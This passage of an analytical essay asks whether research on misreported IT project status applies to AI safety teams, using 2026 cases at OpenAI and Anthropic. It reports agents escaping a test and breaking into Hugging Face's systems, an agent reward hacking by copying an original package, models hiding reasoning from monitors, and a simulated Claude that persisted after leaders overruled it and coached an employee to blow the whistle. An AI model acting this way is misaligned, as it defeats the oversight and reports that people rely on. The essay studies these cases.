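So stopping the test in June might not have been enough to prevent the break-in. The agents that set up the new board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old one was running, and they might have tried the same thing in the next test. Somebody probably had to connect the May sighting with the June alert and see that there was a problem with the model as well as the network. On HealthCare.gov, too, several groups each knew part of the bad news, and nobody put the parts together.

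OpenAI's two documents differ slightly about how much it was at fault. The technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the shorter account OpenAI admits a failure by saying they "should have".

No outsider has published a check of OpenAI's account of May and June. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Forlini reports that it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, after the early warnings. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company in that position would rather say that its staff misunderstood a warning than disregarded one. But OpenAI did publish the May sighting, even though it makes the company look worse.

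### Better alerts, and who acts on them

OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

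The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this sort of behaviour. They may do worse on something unfamiliar. An alert also helps only if someone understands it. The June alert went off two weeks before the break-in, and the responders found the message board, but the test continued.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test would continue unless somebody decided to stop it. The new rule should make it easier for a junior member of staff to interrupt expensive work, because she no longer has to prove that something is wrong. It would have helped in June only if the alert had been classed as one of the most severe.

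The company is also writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop or restart a run. These rules deal with the uncertainty in Park's second judgement, where a person agrees that somebody should report a problem but doesn't think it is her job.

SB 53's quarterly reports to directors could easily arrive too late in a case like this, where only about six weeks passed between the May sighting and the break-in.

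### The employees who wrote to executives

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman of The New York Times saw the messages and described them on 29 September in an article that DT Next also published as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

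Sarens and Nuijten would probably say that OpenAI overruled them, not that it ignored them as the headline says, because executives who reply with a reason have heard the warning. The executives reportedly cited the release date, which is harder to defend than an argument that the risk was small or that the existing monitoring was good enough.

The warning was also close to right, since OpenAI later concluded that monitoring would have caught the agents before the break-in, though the employees may have meant a different kind of monitoring. A general complaint that monitoring is inadequate also gives an executive less to act on than a report that agents are already on the internet. Reporters had little reason to look for employees whose fears proved unfounded, so we can't tell from the article how often such warnings are right.

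Two other employees said that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing, which OpenAI brushed aside or acted on too slowly. Employees also said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The article doesn't say which executives received the emails, so Altman may never have seen them.

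OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told The Times that the company was committed to safety, took reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some of its AI development. In his quoted remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of emails. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright and discloses this in the article.

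People outside OpenAI had mixed success reporting problems too. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote back that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. One of the researchers said, "We just felt like they were angry at us." Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The researchers risked less than an employee would have, because Stuckey had no control over their careers.

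In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, told OpenAI about a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report sat in OpenAI's official reporting system until Patrick Wardle, who works at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. The formal channel might have worked eventually, but an outsider without friends at OpenAI would have had to wait.

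### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about models the companies had not released. It cited more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah. Some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. They also disagreed about whether future models should stay inside the companies.

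One fear was that rewarding models for passing tests during training also teaches them to cheat. Another was that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a safety team could report honestly and still be wrong, because the models would be a source of error. Hidden or misleading reasoning would also weaken OpenAI's new alerts, which depend partly on what models write while they reason.

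Some sources felt top executives had lost touch with the risks, according to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026). Employees also feared that leaders would put profits ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the Axios report didn't name these employees or include the executives' response to that charge.

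Both companies did reply to the wider concerns. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model isn't safe just because it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases even if that hurt the company, as IBTimes UK reported.

The published accounts are weaker evidence of a reporting failure than the emails, because they describe a debate inside the companies but don't identify a warning that a particular executive received and dismissed. People who talk to a reporter may have tried their managers first without success, or they may have assumed that trying was pointless.

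### When executives acted

The clearest case of executives acting on bad news is GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercially important model. OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release the model because its researchers had raised security concerns. In November it said it was holding the model back until the company had more time to meet its safety standards, so OpenAI may still release it.

OpenAI had already acted on uncertain news about an earlier model, Astra. In August, after an internal evaluation, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which a model could, for example, attack well-protected targets with little or no human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, and said it would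 ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model. Executives could have waited for a firmer answer before acting. OpenAI had not said who made the decision, according to TNW.

News also moved much faster inside OpenAI on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a fault in the network settings. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. But Frenkel and colleagues reported that a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. The quick response to this alert therefore doesn't show how often the system detects such problems.

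Less is public about Anthropic. In mid-August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. But it did delay the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The delay shows that somebody with authority took a problem seriously, but not who raised it or how many people had to raise it before anyone acted.

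The employees' emails date from before the Hugging Face break-in became public, and all of OpenAI's good examples date from after. Executives may have learned from the incident. They may also have seen that ignoring a warning had become riskier, now that lawmakers, prosecutors and reporters were watching. Executives would behave the same way under either explanation unless the attention faded.

### Mistake, slant, silence or ignored warning?

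The cases fall roughly into the four kinds of failure that people call watermelon reporting, although some fit more than one.

| Case | Likeliest kind | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The May sighting of the message board | Silence or mistake | Whom the team told |
| The decision on 27 June to let the test run | Mistake | Only OpenAI has described it |
| The leaders' incomplete picture on 5–6 July | Mistake | Why nobody told them about the board |
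| The employees' emails about monitoring | Ignored warning | The executives' side is missing |
| Hacktron's and Objective-See's reports | Warnings ignored at first | OpenAI says it acted on such flaws immediately |
| Fears about unreleased models | Unclear | No specific warning is public |

Even an honest safety team can't report a failure it hasn't detected. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

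None of these cases is a clear example of slant. To find one, an investigator would need to compare what a team knew with what it reported to the people above it, and neither company has published those reports. Executives at OpenAI may have received summaries that made the June alert sound routine, as Ambler's managers did with his complaints, but there is no public evidence of this.

Silence is even harder to find, because an employee who decides against sending a warning leaves no email for a reporter to obtain. Suppose 100 employees notice a safety problem. Sixty say nothing and 40 warn executives, who act on 30 of the warnings and ignore 10. If reporters hear about five of the ignored warnings and one of the silences, ignored warnings will look five times as common as silence, when silence was really six times as common. So the public cases of 2026, which are mostly mistakes and ignored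 warnings, can't show that silence is rare at AI companies. The Alabama subpoena might bring out internal messages that reveal slant, but it is less likely to reveal silence unless employees told each other what they weren't telling their managers.

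## Which findings carry over to AI safety teams?

Most of the findings from IT projects probably apply to AI safety teams in some form, but honest mistakes are likely to matter more there, so candour alone will fix less. These conclusions rest on comparison, because no published study seems to have measured how accurately AI safety teams report to executives, or why their members stay silent.

The comparison also depends on whose work a team is reporting on. A team that tests a model its colleagues built is in roughly the position of an auditor, but a team that reports on its own safeguards, such as software that monitors a model for dangerous behaviour, is more like a project manager describing their own work.

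### What AI staff have said about speaking up

The most relevant study is a survey by Coventry University and AIWI, a nonprofit that promotes protections for AI employees. It asks staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, what stops them from speaking up and how concerns are evaluated. No results appear to have been published by November 2026. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which should make them more candid but also makes it harder to check that they work at one of the six. AIWI plans to catch impostors with questions about trivial details that only insiders would know.

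A survey of AI workers is less useful here than its headline suggests. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity. But the concern could be about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once failed to challenge an exaggerated sales claim would count. Someone who kept quiet in the meeting may also have told their manager afterwards. The term "AI workers" also covers many people who have nothing to do with safety teams.

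Interviews with engineers produced similar findings. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (The University of Manchester, 2026) describes a study in which Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They could readily name the risks of their systems and the safeguards they wanted, but many lacked the authority to add those safeguards, and Vlasceanu says that raising concerns harmed them professionally. In terms of Park's three judgements, these engineers knew that somebody ought to speak up but still had reasons not to. Unlike safety staff, though, most of them didn't have the job of giving warnings.

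AIWI has also interviewed insiders at the leading AI companies. According to *Call on AI companies*, many didn't know about their company's internal channels or didn't trust them, and they expected subtle consequences for speaking up rather than dismissal. That expectation is consistent with the experiments in which people came to dislike innocent bearers of bad news.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture because its safety framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. The following month, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promised both, so the low score no longer reflects the company's written commitments. Policies are easier to study than employees' fears, but a written promise doesn't show whether staff believe it.

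### How the two settings differ

An IT project has a budget, a delivery date and a list of functions, even if managers later revise them, but a safety team often has no agreed standard for "safe". After its models broke into Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Two testers could honestly rate such a model differently, one red and one green, if they had different set-ups in mind.

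A safety team may also never find out that its report was wrong. An IT manager who reports a false green can expect to be found out after delivery, when a payroll system, for example, either pays people correctly or doesn't. But a model that does no harm for a year may be safe, or it may not yet have met the situation in which it is dangerous. Test results can be just as hard to interpret. Before the break-in, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that hacking evaluation, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. A failure on one of them could reflect a limit of the model or a fault in the test.

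A safety team that evaluates another team's model has a clearer duty to report problems than the model's builders do, and less to lose. But both teams work for the same executives, so the safety team is most like the internal auditors whom Keil and Robey interviewed, some of whom stayed silent to protect their careers.

Safety staff may hold stronger convictions about their work than most project managers do. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his comments in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some AI workers urged top executives to pause development. Such worries go back at least to 2024, when Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an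 Afterthought* described a government-commissioned report on them. Conviction should make silence less common, but it may also lead people to overstate a danger so that executives take it seriously.

Finally, much of the possible harm from AI would fall on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's tests. Some IT failures also hurt the public, as HealthCare.gov's did, but an executive who ignores warnings about a payroll system mostly damages her own organisation. An executive who considers only her own company's losses might knowingly accept a risk that outsiders would not, and a more honest report wouldn't change her mind.

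### The verdicts

These verdicts are judgements about whether the reasons behind each finding still apply.

| Finding from IT projects | Reports on another team's model | Reports on the team's own safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Error and bias together distort reports | Carries over, with more error | Carries over, probably with more error |
| People report more readily when somebody else is at fault | Carries over, changed | Carries over |
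| People feel less need to report when there is time to fix the problem | Not shown | Carries over |
| People are more willing to report when many could suffer | Carries over, changed | Not shown |
| Power discourages honest reports and trust encourages them | Carries over | Carries over |
| Scrutiny can make people reveal less | Carries over, changed | Not shown |
| Colour ratings hide trouble | Only the arithmetic carries over | Only the arithmetic carries over |
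| Executives discount messengers who lack standing | Carries over, changed | Carries over, changed |

### Why candour repairs less

The model of error and bias applies to any report whose author first judges an uncertain condition and then decides what to say about it. This includes safety reports, although their errors are probably larger than those in IT project reports.

In the invented IT example, the manager of a red project recognised it as red 70% of the time. Suppose a safety team perceives a red model as red only 40% of the time, as amber 40% and as green 20%. Suppose also that it slants its reports exactly as the IT manager did. The chances of each report are then:

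- red: 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%
- amber: (0.40 × 0.40) + (0.40 × 0.60) = 40%
- green: (0.40 × 0.10) + (0.40 × 0.40) + 0.20 = 40%

The next table compares the two examples, and adds what would happen if somebody removed either the bias or the error completely.

| Chance of a green report when the truth is red | IT project | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| With both error and bias | 22% | 40% |
| With perfect honesty | 5% | 20% |
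| With perfect measurement | 10% | 10% |

A perfectly honest safety team would still call a red model green 20% of the time, almost as often as the IT manager who slants his reports does for a red project (22%). Perfect honesty removes about three quarters of the false greens in the IT example but only half for the AI model. The AI executive would gain more from perfect measurement than from perfect honesty, which is the reverse of the IT case.

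This result depends on the invented numbers, which are hard to replace with real ones. To measure how often teams mistake red models for green, a researcher would have to know which models were really red. The events at OpenAI give some reason to expect large errors, since the staff who handled the June alert found the agents' message board and still advised that the test did not have to stop.

A team may make smaller errors when it reports on its own safeguards, because it can attack a monitor and count how many attacks the monitor catches. But that count covers only the attacks the team thought of. OpenAI's replay of the break-in had a similar limitation.

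### Fault and time

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants were more willing to report a defect that an outside supplier had caused. Safety staff who find a fault in another team's model are also not to blame for it, which should make it easier for them to speak up. However, the model's builders are their colleagues, and a tester may hesitate to embarrass people whose help she will need later.

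She also loses some of this advantage once she has approved a model. If she passes it in March and discovers in May that it can get around its restrictions, reporting the problem also calls her own test into question. Safety staff may therefore be least candid about models that are already in use.

The finding carries over directly to a safety team's own safeguards. The engineer who knows best what a monitor misses is often the one who built it, and so is in the same position as the participants who had caused the defect themselves.

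In the same experiment, people felt less need to report a defect when delivery was a year away. For an AI model, the release date may be a poor guide to how much time is left. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only, so it had no public release date. When a model does have one, the date may create both urgency to report problems and pressure to stay silent, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

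Work on a safeguard is closer to the situation in the experiment. Suppose a monitor must be ready for a launch in three months and its builders find that it misses a third of attacks. They can reasonably hope to fix it, and may prefer to try before telling anyone.

### How much harm, and how likely?

In Park's experiment on software bugs, participants were much more willing to report a bug that endangered many people. Safety staff who think a model could hurt many people will probably feel a strong duty to say so.

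This finding carries over only with a reservation, because the participants knew that the bug was real, while safety staff often disagree about whether the harm will happen at all. A 1% chance of harming 100 million people has the same expected harm as the certainty of harming 1 million, but people may react to the two differently. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that the harm won't happen has an easy excuse to wait for more evidence.

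Park's result is a poor guide for a team's own safeguards because his scenario removed the blame and liability that can lead people to hide serious harm.

### Power, pay and other jobs

The findings on power and trust carry over most easily, because they require only a superior who controls a subordinate's career. An AI company may have additional power over employees who hold valuable equity they could lose. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes public disputes at OpenAI over clauses that restricted criticism of the company and allowed it to claw back equity. The disputes led up to a June 2024 campaign for a "right to warn". The institute found no new public reports of retaliation at OpenAI between its summer 2025 edition and November 2025.

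An executive should have less power over staff who can easily find other jobs. An experienced safety researcher can probably do so more easily than the auditor with a house and a family who wouldn't go over his manager's head. But 42% of the respondents who gave Movchan their reasons for silence feared blacklisting, so many apparently doubted that they could just move to another AI company. Outside jobs also make it easier to leave without having persuaded the executive. Brookings' *Researchers united* notes that some staff resigned after finding they couldn't do enough to change their company's direction, and that others will take their place. If the person who resigns is the one who understood the problem, the executive may know less about it than before.

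Nobody seems to have measured trust between safety teams and executives, but the reasons why trust encourages candour apply in either setting.

### Who becomes evasive under scrutiny?

In the state government study by Keil and colleagues, project teams sometimes revealed less as auditors questioned them more. A safety team that tests other people's models is in the auditors' position, so the developers of those models might become evasive. They could supply a version too late for it to be tested properly, or answer only the exact question they were asked, as Project A's staff did. The executive would then receive an honest safety report based on incomplete information. Nobody has documented this cycle at an AI company, so the finding justifies watching for evasion but not testing less.

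Outside auditors can also review a safety team's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors read not only raw test results but also a company's informal analyses and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. This would help an auditor see whether a warning was softened on its way up to management. But staff who know an outsider will read their informal notes may stop writing down their doubts. The IT study doesn't show how likely that is. Agreeing beforehand on what auditors will see, as Project E's managers did, might make it less likely.

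### One colour for many safeguards

AI companies don't seem to publish traffic-light ratings of their safety work, so the evidence that managers avoid red ratings because of their consequences doesn't transfer directly. But the arithmetic of combining ratings applies to any company that sums up several safeguards in one rating.

One failed safeguard among ten would disappear in an average, just as one red workstream did. Whether the whole system should count as red depends on whether an agent has to get past every safeguard or only one. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently. An agent that has to get past both will succeed 1% of the time, but if a gap in either one is enough, it will succeed 19% of the time. An executive who sees only two ambers, or one amber for the pair, can't tell which of these rates applies.

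AI companies can also re-baseline, because rewriting a safety policy can change a model's status without changing the model. OpenAI's recent revision added reviews, so a new policy isn't suspicious in itself. But an executive would learn more from a report that applied both the old and new rules.

### Why good warnings may look like false alarms

Messengers in Cuellar's experiment were more persuasive when giving warnings was part of their official role, as it is for a safety team. But some warnings will come from outside the safety team. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that people several levels below senior management create and observe risks, and that staff may discover new ones by chance. An engineer who notices something strange in a training run has the same problem as the tester on an IT project, and her warning may have to pass through several managers.

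Safety teams may also find it harder to stay credible, because the dangers they warn about are rare. In the invented example of the auditors, the more accurate one warned about 90% of failing projects and 10% of healthy ones. With 20 failing projects in every 100, 69% of his warnings were right. If a safety team had the same accuracy but only 2 models in every 100 were dangerous, it would warn on average about 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so only about 16% of its warnings would be right. The team would seem far more prone to false alarms than the auditor, despite being just as skilled.

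An executive who acts on the warnings may make this worse. If she holds back a dangerous model, it does no visible harm, so she may conclude that the team was worried about nothing. IT auditors have a milder version of this problem, since a project rescued in time also looks as if it was never in danger.

A team that reports a failure in its own safeguard is speaking against its own interest, which should make the warning more believable. But the report might also make the executive doubt the team's competence and trust its next report less. The experiments on ignored warnings don't seem to have tested either possibility.

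### AI agents as a source of rosy reports

AI agents can produce misleading results before any person decides what to report. No 2025 or 2026 study seems to have measured how often agents overstate their own results in the work behind safety reports. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's review of cheating after the break-in. One agent was supposed to recreate a software package, but it exploited a flaw in the testing interface to copy the original into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI also found that such complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in.

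Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the agent had rebuilt the package. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same trick would make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it was, which would at least be an error on the cautious side. But if the task had been to repair a safeguard, a copied or faked solution could make a broken safeguard look sound.

OpenAI is now training models with graders that reward them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This resembles rewarding employees for reporting trouble and could have the same drawback, since a model might learn to call a task broken when it is just hard.

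Agents don't always favour good news. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude told Anthropic's leaders that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test. After a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns, Claude kept raising them and coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. The lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability, though this was only one fictional scenario. An agent that keeps repeating a warning may be less likely than a nervous employee to stay silent, but it is also harder to overrule when it is wrong.

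### Should any of this carry over?

A sceptic could argue that the research on IT projects addresses a problem AI companies don't have. Their employees have spoken up by emailing executives, resigning in public and talking to reporters. The failures that became public in 2026 were mostly mistakes and ignored warnings. Much of the IT evidence is also weak, because it comes from students with imaginary bosses or from surveys that can't separate cause from effect. Applying it to a different job in a different industry makes the conclusions even less certain.

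The remedies may carry over even less well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, warns against treating a safety culture as a component an organisation can install. The elements of a safety culture grow out of how people in a particular organisation work together, so they don't reduce risk by a predictable amount. For example, quarterly meetings between auditors and managers might help a state agency but not OpenAI.

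This is a good reason not to apply figures from IT projects to AI safety teams, or to promise that a remedy will work. For example, a study of 56 software project managers found that 60% of reports were biased, but we can't infer the same rate for safety reports.

The objection is much less persuasive against the underlying mechanisms. The arithmetic of error, bias and averages is the same in any industry. Rosen and Tesser found that people hesitated to give a stranger bad news about a phone call, so the reluctance can't depend on anything peculiar to IT. Executives at AI companies control their employees' careers, as executives elsewhere do.

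AI staff speak openly about the industry's risks, but that also doesn't mean they will report problems in their own work to managers. It is probably easier to argue that the industry should slow down than to tell a vice president that the monitor you built doesn't work. When Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", which suggests that colleagues had been discussing these fears among themselves. In the 1972 waiting-room experiment, people also told a bystander bad news more readily than they told the person it affected.

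AIWI found that in most of the whistleblowing cases it collected, people first raised their concerns internally and usually reported them outside when that failed. But this collection, like the public cases of 2026, leaves out everyone who stayed silent.

Rejecting the comparison with IT projects would leave executives to assume that staff who care so much about safety will report problems. MIT Sloan Management Review calls a similar assumption about IT staff naive. Strong convictions may make people at an AI company more likely to speak up, but no study has shown this.
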